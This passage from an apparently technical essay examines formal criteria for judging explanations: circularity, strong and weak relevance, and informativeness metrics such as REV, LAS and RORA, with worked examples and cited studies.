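However, the printed definition mistakenly allows k to be 1. The path is then a single proposition with no links, so its first and last members are the same and the condition on R holds vacuously. Since every explanation has at least one proposition, every explanation is circular under this definition. Requiring k ≥ 2, so that the path has at least one link, corrects the error. The shortest circle is then a link from a proposition to itself, and the printed definition of strong relevance happens to require such a link for the prediction.

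Kotonya and Toni give a circularity score for argumentative explanations but not for deductive ones. The score detects only links that begin and end at the same argument, so if p2 and p3 were arguments supporting each other, it would be 0, the best possible. A better graded score is the share of propositions that lie on a cycle, which is 2/5 for the circular bridge rationale.

### Links that run both ways

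The criterion does not work for links without a direction, such as "shares a subject with". If R contains (p, q), it also contains (q, p), so following the two arrows leads back to p. Every linked pair therefore counts as a circle, and only explanations with no links are non-circular.

Ignoring the direction of the links between statements and looking for loops of three or more doesn't help. Three statements about daffodils form a triangle because they share a subject, even when the explanation isn't circular.

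"Supports" is a less obvious case. In probability theory, p is often said to support q if learning p makes q more likely. But when neither has probability zero,

```
P(q | p) > P(q)   exactly when   P(p and q) > P(p) × P(q)
                  exactly when   P(p | q) > P(p)
```

If support is symmetric, so that q supports p whenever p supports q, every supporting link is a circle. Chronological order has the opposite problem, because nothing can come before itself and an accurate timeline always passes the non-circularity test. The test is informative only for a relation such as "the text offers p as a reason for q", which has a direction but can still form a circle.

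### Circles hidden by paraphrase

The cycle check sees only labels such as p1 and p2, so a writer can hide a circle by changing the wording. Consider a rationale for the claim that a supplement improves memory:

- a: the supplement improves people's memory.
- b: so the company's advertisement for it is accurate.
- c: so people remember better if they take the supplement.

The arrows run from a to b and from b to c, and the check finds no cycle. But c is a in other words. The remedy is to merge equivalent propositions before checking:

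```
[p]       = the group of propositions equivalent to p
merged R  = all pairs ([p], [q]) such that (p, q) is in R
```

When a and c are in one group, the arrows run from that group to b and back, so topological sorting stops immediately. If a rationale consists only of a claim and a "reason" that rewords it, merging the two turns the link between them into a self-link.

Merging brings back the need for a judge. The natural test for equivalence is entailment in both directions, and an NLI model or a language model can get this wrong. It can miss a paraphrase, which leaves a circle undetected, or merge two different propositions, which can create a circle out of good reasoning. In the bridge example, a judge that overlooks the words "the inspector reported" will merge p1 with p3, turning an ordinary inference from a report to a fact into a self-link. Errors can also spread, because a judge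 that equates p with q, and q with r, puts p and r in one group even if it would have judged them different when comparing them directly.

The harm from a false merge depends on the shape of the rationale. In a chain of ten propositions, a path connects every pair, so any of the 45 possible false merges creates a cycle. If nine reasons each point directly to the verdict, only the nine merges that pair a reason with the verdict create one. If the judge wrongly merges each pair with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, it will report a false cycle in about 60% of sound chains but only about 17% of sound rationales with the flatter structure. A cycle that appears only after merging is therefore a reason to reread the text, since the merge may be wrong, whereas a cycle in the original graph is a definite failure if the arrows are correct.

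Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, used a form of merging to study why models that write a long chain of thought before answering sometimes keep repeating a passage and never reach a conclusion. They represented each sentence by the average of the model's internal activations, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, and drew an arrow from each sentence's cluster to that of the next. In the case they plot, the path was already going round the same clusters well before the model repeated anything word for word.

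These arrows record only the order of the sentences, and a text of more than 200 sentences has to revisit some cluster. Every long text in this format would therefore fail under Definition 6. A regular cycle through the same clusters is the warning sign, since a single return is not evidence of circularity. Such loops also differ from the supplement rationale, which reaches its conclusion, but only by assuming it.

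The loops mostly affect weaker models on certain tasks. Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause them, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got stuck repeating statements in 45% of its attempts, and Qwen3-32B in 4%. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in thinking mode, the figure was 0.3%.

An evaluator can also skip the graph and ask a language model whether a text is circular. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability, among others, by having GPT-4o insert faulty steps into correct solutions to mathematics problems. On the 758 solutions with circular steps, people scored 81.7 and the best of 25 models scored 63.8, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. Those models are around two years old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark also counts circular logic as a kind of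 redundancy, meaning an unnecessary return to an earlier step, but removing the circular premise from the supplement rationale would leave nothing.

False alarms are another risk. According to *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), models generally detect logical fallacies well but over-analyse, and so find many that aren't there. Reasoning models were often worse at this than plainer ones such as Grok-2. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) reports that language models treat unresolved circular truth dependence as contradiction, which is a different fault. If two statements each say only that the other is true, they can both be true or both be false. Nothing settles which, but the statements don't contradict each other. A judge that makes this mistake will report circularity as a failure of coherence.

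### Begging the question

Definition 6 treats circularity as a fault of form, and philosophers disagree about whether that is where the fault lies. An argument begs the question if it assumes what it is supposed to prove. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), held that every syllogism does this if someone offers it as a proof of its conclusion. Applied to the daffodil example, his charge runs as follows:

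1. The argument is that all perennials live for at least two years, daffodils are perennials, and so daffodils live for at least two years.
2. Nobody is entitled to assert the first premise, about all perennials, without already being entitled to assert it of daffodils.
3. An argument whose premise depends on its conclusion in this way begs the question.
4. So this argument begs the question, as does any other that applies a general premise to a case.

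Mill thought the real inference goes from observed cases to the new case. He still considered syllogisms useful, because the general statement records that inference and helps people check it.

The graph of the daffodil argument has no cycle, so if Mill is right, a great many arguments that beg the question pass Definition 6. The usual reply is to deny step 2. A reader can learn from a dictionary that perennials live for at least two years, and from a gardening book that daffodils are perennials, without having thought about how long daffodils live. Step 2 is much more convincing when the general premise comes from checking every case. If a gardener knows that everything in a flower bed survived the winter because she looked at each plant, including the daffodils, she learns nothing by deducing that the daffodils survived.

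This reply places the fault in the grounds of the person using the argument rather than in the argument's form. The same words can beg the question for the gardener but not for someone she tells. Douglas Walton defended a related view in *Begging the Question as a Pragmatic Fallacy* (1994), where he argued that circular reasoning isn't always a fallacy but becomes one when a speaker uses it in a discussion to escape the burden of proving a disputed point. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Begging the Question* (1999) also considers an argument's purpose. If the purpose is to justify a belief, the test is whether the person who needs a reason for the premise has one that doesn't depend on the conclusion.

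One argument for the views about grounds is that a purely formal test rejects too many arguments. The premises of any valid argument already guarantee its conclusion, so if containing the conclusion were the fault, every valid argument would have it. The formal test is right to reject "p, therefore p", which looks defective whoever uses it, but it is unreliable in other cases. The views about grounds can also explain this defect, because nobody can have a reason for p that is independent of p.

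If a rationale should be judged by its grounds, Definition 6 wrongly passes the supplement rationale, at least before merging, and wrongly fails some harmless rationales. Suppose the bridge inspector had also been right about forty other bridges. The arrow from p3 back to p2 would still make a circle, but the inspector's record would support p2 without it. After finding a cycle, an evaluator should therefore remove the link that closes it and check whether the rest of the argument still supports the conclusion.

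In fact verification, evaluators can use the evidence to test whether an explanation has independent grounds. For each proposition with no arrow coming in, they can check whether the evidence supports it without assuming the claim. The inspector's report passes if it is in the evidence. Vicuna's one-sentence explanation about the Amber Alert programme fails because its only premise was the claim itself.

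Carl Hempel described a different kind of apparent circle in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). A galaxy's movement away from us explains why its light is redder than it would otherwise be, and the reddening is our evidence that the galaxy is moving away. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the fact they explain is an indispensable part of the evidence for them. They aren't viciously circular, because explaining a fact is different from giving evidence for it. The reasoning would be circular only if someone also cited the movement to prove that the light had reddened.

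Ordinary fact-checks can have the same structure. Suppose the claim is that a street lost power overnight, and the evidence is that all its digital clocks were flashing in the morning. The rationale might say that the flashing clocks show a power cut, and that the power cut reset the clocks. An evaluator who puts both relations into R will find a cycle even though the rationale is good. The check should cover one kind of link at a time, and for a verdict the relevant kind is "is a reason to believe".

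### How people and models respond to circular arguments

In *Circular Reasoning* (2002), Lance Rips tested whether people care about an argument's form, its grounds or both. He varied whether an argument repeated an earlier claim, whether the repetition fell within the same line of justification, and whether the claim rested on information that both sides accepted. The first two factors strongly affected whether people judged an argument circular, while the third had almost no effect. Repetition and accepted information affected whether people judged the argument reasonable, but the place of the repetition made little difference.

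So people use "circular" in a sense fairly close to Definition 6 with paraphrases merged, while their use of "reasonable" is closer to the views of Walton and Sinnott-Armstrong. Someone running a human evaluation has to choose whether to ask if a rationale is circular or if it is reasonable, because the answers can differ.

People also find some circular arguments stronger than others. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), used a dialogue in which a speaker suspects a thunderstorm because of a loud noise, then insists that the noise was thunder because there is a thunderstorm. Readers found the argument more convincing when the setting made an aeroplane an unlikely source of the noise. This is sensible because the noise alone is then better evidence of a thunderstorm.

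Baum, Danovitch and Keil, in *Children's Sensitivity to Circular Explanations* (2008), found that children of five or six already prefer an explanation with new information to one that repeats the question, and that they improve until about ten. Adults can still accept an empty reason, one that adds no information, when little is at stake. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a stranger with five pages to copy asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. About 60% agreed when the stranger gave no reason, 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% when it was "because I have to make copies". When the stranger had twenty pages, the empty reason no longer raised agreement.

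Language models seem to resist circular arguments better than most other fallacious ones. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model answered correctly and did not then get wrong when told a falsehood without any argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-405B resisted circular arguments 89% of the time, compared with an average of 70% across ten fallacies and 19% for equivocation, which exploits a word's double meaning. All six models resisted circular arguments better than the average fallacy, though GPT-3.5 was still persuaded almost half the time. The arguments also contained invented facts, so it isn't clear how much the circularity contributed to persuading the models.

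### Measuring what a rationale adds

Rationales that restate the answer are common. In Zarharan and colleagues' human evaluation, more than a third of the explanations that GPT-4 wrote without being shown examples were disqualified for repetition. A cycle check with merging can catch rationales that only restate the answer. Others may mix restatement with a little substance, and these are better judged by how much they add.

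Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure this against a vacuous rationale, a sentence that joins the question to the answer and does nothing else. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale b is that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. The score for a rationale r is

```
REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g'[b](y)
```

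where x is the question and y the answer. Both g and g' are language models that the researchers fine-tuned to produce the answer. The model g' receives only b, while g receives r as well, and g[r, b](y) is the probability that g gives to y.

For example, suppose g' gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5, and g gives it 0.9 when the rationale is that cold slows the growth of mould. With natural logarithms, REV = log 0.9 − log 0.5 = 0.59. If r only repeats b, g should also give 0.5, and the score is 0. If r is about pantries and g gives 0.1, the score is −1.61. The score for a set of rationales is their average.

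Chen and colleagues compared rationales from people and from a fine-tuned model on four datasets. ECQA and CoS-E contain common-sense questions, QuaRTz contains questions about how one quantity affects another, and e-SNLI contains natural language inference problems.

| Dataset | Human-written | Model, given the correct answer | Model, answer before rationale | Model, rationale before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
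| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The e-SNLI scores are close to zero because most of those rationales, including the human ones, follow a template such as "A implies B". For a sample of 230 ECQA questions, crowdworkers ranked the four sources in the same order as REV. A high score doesn't mean the answer is right. GPT-3's chain-of-thought rationales averaged 0.92 and those of LaMDA, an older Google model, averaged 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

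Individual scores are harder to trust than averages. When the question was where people keep old pictures, "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" only restated the answer, yet it scored 0.34. When the question was what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day, a rationale that said little more than that they get tired scored 1.36, far above the average for human-written ones. The nonsensical "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason for putting a car in the driveway, almost as high as the human-written reason, which scored 0.48.

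The score of 1.36 means that the rationale made the answer nearly four times as probable, so g' can't have given the answer a probability above about 26%, even though b contains it. This is because g' receives b without the question and has to predict which words in the sentence are the answer. A rationale that points to the right words therefore raises the score even if it gives no reason for them. In *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a "rationale" that merely repeated the question scored 0.436, which fits this explanation.

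An older measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), asks whether a rationale helps an observer predict what the model will answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a second language model as the observer. A rationale leaks if the observer can get the model's answer from the rationale alone, without the question. The score is

```
gain = (observer correct with input and rationale)
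       − (observer correct with input only)

LAS  = ½ × (average gain, leaking rationales)
     + ½ × (average gain, non-leaking rationales)
```

where "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak. Among these, the observer improves from 80% to 100%, while among the other ten it drops from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 17 points, but LAS is only (20 − 10)/2 = 5, because the ten rationales that didn't give the answer away count as much as the 90 that did.

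Hase and colleagues reasonably don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. A good reason usually makes the answer obvious, and they estimate that human-written rationales leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. The leakage that LAS adjusts for therefore includes both good reasons and restatements. Crowdworkers' ratings of the rationales correlated more strongly with leakage than with any other measure in the study, including whether the rationale helped the observer. Raters may therefore be rewarding some rationales for revealing the answer.

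Jiang and colleagues object that both measures break down when restatements give the label away completely. If b already makes the answer certain, no rationale can add to it, and REV has nothing left to measure. If every rationale leaks, one of the two LAS groups is empty and the score is undefined. Their own measure, RORA, tries to make the evaluator ignore the giveaway:

1. A small, simple classifier learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most are probably giveaways, because it is too weak to follow an argument.
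2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, leaving the rest of the rationale largely intact.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on features that change between them.

The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), where the first probability comes from this evaluator and the second from a model that sees only the question. The test used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A good measure should give similar scores to the first two columns and lower scores to the last two.

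| Measure | Human-written | Human-written, plus "The answer is True" | Question and answer restated | "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

The scales differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. RORA's ordering is correct, while REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. For rationales written by language models, RORA's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.36 and REV's at 0.05. On ECQA, where each question has its own possible answers, REV did much better and scored restatements close to zero. Fact verification is like StrategyQA in that its verdicts, such as "supported" or "refuted", come from a short fixed list, so the objection to REV fully applies to it.

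None of these measures replaces the cycle check. The circular bridge rationale contains an inspector's report and a fact about the bridge's design, so it could score well on all three. The measures also require training on many rationales with labels, which someone evaluating a single text won't have.

A cheaper option is to ask a language model. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a large Qwen3 model rates rationales about misinformation from 1 to 5 on whether they add knowledge beyond the claim. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists informativeness and repetition as separate attributes, which makes sense because a rationale can add a fact and still repeat itself. In fact verification, the question needs careful wording because the evidence sometimes states the claim outright, and the best possible rationale then just points to the relevant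 passage. A judge should count that as information, since it shows the reader what to check even though it adds almost nothing to the content of the claim.

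## Strong and weak relevance

A rationale without circles can still contain statements that have nothing to do with the verdict. Suppose someone adds "the council painted the bridge green" to the bridge rationale and draws no arrow from it. The graph still has no cycle, so the rationale still passes. Kotonya and Toni exclude such additions with two criteria, one stricter than the other, in their Definitions 7 and 8:

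```
(P, R) is strongly relevant   when   (p, ŷ) is in R for every p in P

(P, R) is weakly relevant     when   for every p in P
                                     there are p'1, ..., p'k in P such that
                                     p'1 = p,  p'k = ŷ,  and
                                     (p'1, p'2), ..., (p'k-1, p'k) are all in R
```

Strong relevance requires a direct arrow, and weak relevance only a path. Each criterion has a score, which is the share of propositions that meet it:

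```
Rel_strong(E) = (1/N) × number of p in P with (p, ŷ) in R
Rel_weak(E)   = (1/N) × number of p in P with a path to ŷ
```

N is the number of propositions, and 1 is the best score. In the daffodil chain, the arrows run from p1 to p2 and from p2 to p3, and p3 stands in for the prediction. Only p2 has an arrow to p3, so the strong score is 1/3. p1 also reaches p3 through p2, so the weak score is at least 2/3. It rises to 1 if p3 counts as connected to itself. The formula for the score doesn't specify whether it does, but Definition 8 counts it, because k can be 1 and a path with one member has no links to check.

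### The prediction's link to itself

Definition 7 applies to every proposition in P, including the prediction ŷ, so it requires an arrow from ŷ to itself. That arrow is a cycle, so no explanation can satisfy both strong relevance and non-circularity as printed. This is almost certainly a slip, since Kotonya and Toni leave the prediction out when they define non-redundancy. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a later paper describing a tool for diagnosing errors in chain-of-thought text, avoids the problem by including in its GPT-5 prompt for identifying a step's premises the rule that a step cannot be a premise to itself.

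The slip also distorts the score. A non-circular explanation can score at most (N − 1)/N for strong relevance, even if every reason directly supports the verdict. The maximum is 1/2 with one reason and 9/10 with nine, so longer rationales can score higher just because they give more reasons.

Definition 8 escapes only because it lets k be 1, which is the same allowance that ruined the printed definition of non-circularity. If an evaluator tidies up both definitions by requiring k ≥ 2, weak relevance breaks too, because the prediction then needs a path of real links back to itself. The better correction is to leave the prediction out of both criteria:

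```
Strong relevance (corrected):   (p, ŷ) is in R for every p in P other than ŷ

Weak relevance (corrected):     every p in P other than ŷ has a path
                                of at least one link to ŷ

Scores (corrected):             the same counts without ŷ, divided by N − 1
```

The daffodil chain now scores 1/2 for strong relevance and 1 for weak. If we redraw it so that p1 and p2 each point to p3, which represents the reasoning more accurately, it scores 1 for both. The wording of the rationale is the same in both versions, so a strong relevance score means little unless the evaluator also reports how the arrows were drawn.

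A rationale that contains only the verdict trivially satisfies both corrected definitions, and its scores are undefined (0/0). An evaluator should require at least one proposition besides the verdict.

### When the two criteria coincide

Any strongly relevant explanation is also weakly relevant, because an arrow from p to ŷ is a path with one link. The strong score therefore cannot exceed the weak one.

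The converse holds if R is transitive, meaning that whenever (a, b) and (b, c) are in R, (a, c) is too. To prove this, take a weakly relevant explanation and any proposition p other than the prediction:

1. Weak relevance guarantees a path from p to ŷ.
2. If the path has only one link, that link is (p, ŷ), as strong relevance requires.
3. If it has more, it begins with two links (p, q) and (q, r). By transitivity (p, r) is also in R, so we can skip q and shorten the path by one link.
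4. Repeating this leaves a single link, which must be (p, ŷ).

For a transitive relation, strong and weak relevance accept the same explanations and give the same scores. Entailment between single statements and chronological order are both transitive, so someone who reads the arrows in either way does not need to choose between the criteria, provided that R contains every pair for which the relation holds. People who draw graphs usually include only the arrows between neighbours, and a good drawing will then fail strong relevance because of the missing arrows.

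The choice matters when A can be connected to B, and B to C, without A being connected to C. "Is an immediate reason for" works this way, since a reason for a reason is not immediate. "Makes more likely" does too, because support can weaken along a chain or even reverse. Shared subject matter can also weaken, as when a sentence about peach trees shares a word with one about bees, which shares a word with one about honey prices.

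### One claim explained in three ways

Suppose the claim is that nobody could walk to a certain island at noon on Saturday, and the verdict is "supported". The evidence includes a tide table from the harbour office. A rationale might draw on these statements:

- a: high tide on Saturday was at 12:10.
- b: the causeway floods for two hours either side of high tide.
- c: there is no other way to reach the island on foot.
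- d: the causeway was under water at noon on Saturday.
- e: the harbour office is well run.
- f: the harbour office won a prize for its website.

Here are three rationales, with ŷ for the claim:

```
Direct:             a ---> ŷ
                    b ---> ŷ
                    c ---> ŷ

Chain:              a ---> d ---> ŷ

With digression:    f ---> e ---> a ---> d ---> ŷ
```

| Rationale | Strong relevance (corrected) | Weak relevance (corrected) |
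|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Chain | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| With digression | 1/4 | 4/4 |

The direct rationale is easy to check, because the reader can ask whether each statement bears on the claim. It also excludes the website prize, since nobody would draw an arrow from the prize to the claim. But it leaves out the step that connects the facts, so the reader has to work out that noon falls within two hours of 12:10 and that the causeway was therefore under water.

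The chain fails strong relevance because it states this step. The time of high tide directly supports only the conclusion that the causeway was flooded, which in turn supports the claim that nobody could walk across. Strong relevance therefore rejects ordinary multi-step reasoning or encourages writers to leave out the middle steps. Strong global coherence is worse in this respect, since it requires every sentence to entail the claim.

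A writer could keep the middle step and still satisfy strong relevance by adding a shortcut arrow from a to ŷ. The definition doesn't penalise extra arrows, so a graph with an arrow from every other node to the verdict always scores 1. Whether the shortcut is legitimate depends on what an arrow means. If an arrow means "immediate reason", the shortcut is false.

The chain gets a perfect score under weak relevance, but so does the digression. Each arrow in the digression is defensible on its own. A prize is some sign of a well-run office, and a well-run office probably publishes accurate tide tables. Yet a reader learns almost nothing about the causeway from the prize, and because weak relevance sets no limit on how far back a rationale can go, the writer could go on to explain who judged it.

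### Support that does not pass along

The digression contains nothing that counts against the verdict, but a chain of reasoning can contain something that does, even when each link is good. Imagine a zoo with 100 animals: 10 penguins, 30 birds that can fly, and 60 animals that are not birds and can't fly. We pick one at random, and someone argues that it is a penguin, so it is a bird, so it can fly.

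```
P(bird)  = 0.40      P(bird | penguin) = 1.00
P(flies) = 0.30      P(flies | bird)   = 0.75
                     P(flies | penguin) = 0
```

The argument "this animal is a penguin, so it is a bird, so it can fly" has a perfect score for weak relevance because each step makes the next more likely. Yet the first premise rules out the conclusion, since penguins cannot fly. Strong relevance handles this case better because the evaluator must ask whether being a penguin is a reason to expect flight.

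Tomoji Shogenji established a sufficient condition for support to carry over, and Roche argued for a less demanding one in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (2012). Shogenji's condition is that q "screens off" p from r, meaning that once we know whether q is true, learning p doesn't change the probability of r. The zoo example violates this condition, because whether a bird is a penguin makes a great difference to whether it can fly.

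When screening off holds, we can calculate how much support gets through. Let the strength of a link be the difference that its first statement makes to its second:

```
s(p, q) = P(q | p) − P(q | not p)
```

By screening off, the probability of r depends on p only through q:

```
P(r | p)     = P(q | p) × P(r | q)      +  [1 − P(q | p)] × P(r | not q)
P(r | not p) = P(q | not p) × P(r | q)  +  [1 − P(q | not p)] × P(r | not q)
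```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

```
s(p, r) = s(p, q) × s(q, r)
```

The strengths of the links multiply, so two positive links make a positive chain, but the chain weakens as it gets longer. With links of strength 0.8, a chain of four has strength 0.41 and a chain of ten has 0.11. The product can't exceed the strength of the weakest link, so if the website prize is weak evidence of how well the office is run, it is at least as weak as evidence about the causeway. In the zoo, the formula would give a strength of 0.5 from penguin to flight, but the true figure is −0.33.

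Few evaluators will have such probabilities, but the calculation is still a reason to distrust long chains of merely suggestive links and to accept long chains of strict deductions, in which support does not weaken from one step to the next.

### Rules between strong and weak

Strong relevance allows one link and weak relevance allows any number, so an evaluator could compromise by limiting the path to two or three links. With a limit of two, the evaluator would accept the causeway chain and reject the digression, because the prize is four links from the claim and the good management of the office is three.

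It is hard to choose how many links to allow. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a dataset of explanations for 1,840 school science questions. Half of the explanations needed one or two steps of reasoning, and the rest needed between three and 17. If each step combines two statements, an explanation with 17 steps must contain a path of at least five links, so a limit of two or three would reject it even if it were sound.

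Systems that build explanations do use such limits, but for a different purpose. *METGEN* (2022), a system tested on EntailmentBank, adds steps until it proves the answer or reaches a maximum depth. The limit keeps the search from running indefinitely and does not imply that a deeper explanation would be bad.

An evaluator who sets a limit must also decide which path to measure when there are several. The shortest is a poor choice because a single shortcut arrow from the prize to the claim would bring the prize within any limit. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), a study of how models represent the structure of their reasoning, measures the longest path from each statement to the answer, partly to avoid skipping premises that a conclusion needs jointly. This works only for graphs without cycles, because a path could repeat a cycle forever. Both measures undercount the steps when a writer packs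 three into one sentence, so path lengths are comparable only between texts split in the same way.

Kotonya and Toni mention another possible rule, requiring links to the input, but don't develop it. One version would require every proposition with no incoming arrow to come from the evidence. The causeway chain passes because the tide table gives the time of high tide. The digression fails unless the evidence mentions the prize. But real evidence is often a long web page, and a digression copied from it would pass.

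The rule also rejects good rationales that add outside knowledge, such as the one about the race track and the yard. *VeriCoT* uses a less strict rule. When a step doesn't follow from what is already established, a language model looks for the missing premises in the source text or in common sense, and the system keeps only those consistent with the earlier statements. An evaluator could similarly accept outside knowledge if the rationale marks it as such.

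For most purposes, it is better to require weak relevance and check separately that each step is sound. The strong relevance score is more useful for describing a rationale's structure. A low score suggests that the rationale has intermediate steps, and a long path is a reason to check for digressions.

### Premises that work only together

Another problem with the direct rationale for the causeway is that its statements support the claim only in combination. The causeway's flooding for two hours either side of high tide doesn't by itself give a reason to think that anyone was stranded at noon on Saturday. The time of high tide doesn't either, for someone who doesn't know that the causeway floods. An evaluator who tests each arrow separately could therefore reject all three.

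R cannot record this, because it consists of pairs. Take two arrows pointing to the same conclusion:

```
p ---> r <--- q
```

They might represent two witnesses, either of whom would be enough, or two halves of one argument, neither of which is worth anything alone. The set {(p, r), (q, r)} is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we need links that start from a group of statements:

```
Two separate reasons:   p -> r
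                        q -> r

One joint reason:       p & q -> r
```

EntailmentBank uses this format. In one of its examples, two facts combine to show that eruptions block sunlight, and that conclusion combines with another fact to give the answer. Dalvi and colleagues call the result an entailment tree. The causeway rationale becomes

```
a & b -> d      (12:10, and two hours either side: under water at noon)
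c & d -> ŷ      (no other way on foot: nobody could walk there)
```

We can define the weak relevance score as before, by breaking each joint link into ordinary arrows, one from each premise, and looking for paths. This tree scores 4/4 for weak relevance and 2/4 for strong. The check on the steps does change, because the evaluator now asks whether a and b together establish d, which they do, instead of whether each does alone.

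Each argument in Kotonya and Toni's argumentative explanations pairs a set of premises with a conclusion, which preserves the grouping that deductive explanations lack. Kotonya and Toni suggest that an evaluator could treat such an argument as a deductive explanation by drawing an arrow from every premise to the conclusion. Doing so discards the grouping and makes every argument strongly relevant (in the corrected sense), however weak its premises are.

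Later methods handle joint support much as entailment trees do. VeriCoT joins all the premises it has found for a step into a single formula, which is meant to entail the step. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps from which someone can verify it, so the step is no longer verifiable if any member is missing.

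They also had GPT-4o identify the premises of each step in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, either by naming them all at once or by considering each earlier step separately. Precision is the share of the links between steps it reported that were right, and recall is the share of the right links that it found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All premises at once | 89.4% | 93.7% |
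| One pair at a time | 75.3% | 99.0% |

When the model extracted links pair by pair, it often reported a premise of a premise as a direct premise. In a relevance test, these mistakes are shortcut arrows, which can raise a chain's strong relevance score even if the text is unchanged. The weak score stays the same if the path was already there. An evaluator who wants to use strong relevance should therefore avoid extracting links this way.

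### How good are well-formed trees?

Entailment trees take a long time to write. Three trained annotators spent about 600 hours building those in EntailmentBank, or roughly 20 minutes per question. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, and a typical step combines two facts into a conclusion.

Dalvi and colleagues then trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to produce such trees. In the easiest task, the model received exactly the facts it needed. In the others, it had to pick them out from around 30 sentences or from a whole corpus.

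| Input | Right facts used (F1) | Right steps (F1) | Tree entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed facts | 99.0 | 51.5 | 35.3% |
| Needed facts among about 30 sentences | 89.1 | 41.4 | 25.6% |
| Whole corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 2.9% |

The strict scoring underestimates the model, because it marks a tree wrong for combining the same facts in a different but valid order. People who judged 50 trees from the easiest task accepted 58% of them. Still, the table shows that finding the right facts is far easier than combining them properly, at least for a model of that period.

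Of 50 imperfect trees, a check for weak relevance could have caught only the two in which an intermediate conclusion led nowhere. About half of the 50 had wrong or missing facts, and about a fifth had the right facts but invalid steps. In one tree with an invalid step, the question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the model concluded that a person outside could see the person inside. A check for weak relevance would miss that error because none of the tree's arrows is missing.

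The format has since spread beyond school science. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) uses it for questions whose answers require several facts. Its method retrieves the basic facts from a collection, and a language model writes the intermediate conclusions.

### Drift in chains of retrieved facts

Before language models could reliably write out their own reasoning, many systems built explanations by linking the question to the answer through a chain of existing sentences that shared words, a task known as multi-hop question answering. Longer chains were more likely to stray from the subject, which researchers call semantic drift. Jansen (2018), in *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs*, gives the example of a system that, while reasoning about how plants grow, adds a sentence about seed funding for a company.

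Jansen measured how often such paths are useful. For 14 school science questions, he collected pairs of sentences in which one shared a word with the question, the other shared a word with the correct answer, and the two had another word in common. He then made 9,784 ratings of how likely each sentence was to help explain the answer.

| Source of sentences | Number of sentences | Pairs with both highly relevant | Pairs with both at least possibly relevant |
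|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations written for such questions | 1,364 | 13.4% | 21.0% |
| Study guides | 2,503 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Simple Wikipedia | 848,920 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

If sharing a word counts as a link, every one of these pairs satisfies weak relevance. In the study guides, 97% of the paths that pass this criterion do not contain two highly relevant sentences. Requiring the two sentences to share at least two words raised the proportion that do from 3.0% to 12.5%, so stricter links help, but not nearly enough.

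Longer random paths are much less likely to be useful. School science questions need four to six facts on average, and Jansen extrapolated that a random path of four sentences would be useful about once in 187,000 tries with the study guides and once in 17 million with Simple Wikipedia. A working system would do better because it would rank the candidates.

Strong relevance excludes digressions only when the arrows stand for actual reasons, not for links as loose as these. For example, the main purpose of a peach tree's flowers is to attract bees for pollination. "The average life span of a worker bee is 1 year" shares a word with that answer, so it has a direct link, but Jansen rated it off topic. Of the study-guide sentences that shared a single word with the answer, 79% were off topic and only 5.2% were highly relevant.

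In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) tested pairs of sentences that a search engine had already ranked. For each of 9,980 science questions, they retrieved up to ten pairs linked by shared words, and three crowdworkers judged whether each pair reasonably justified the answer. About 26% of the 98,780 pairs did. For 24% of the questions, no retrieved pair was valid, although every answer in the source dataset has a valid two-sentence explanation. The crowdworkers' agreement was only fair, and they counted a pair as invalid when there was no majority.

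They also replaced the repeated nouns with letters to see whether the remaining pattern would reveal which explanations were valid. It often did, but not always. The pattern "X contains Y, and Z are in X, so Z are in Y" appears in both of these:

- Cells contain nuclei, and proteins are in cells, so proteins are in nuclei.
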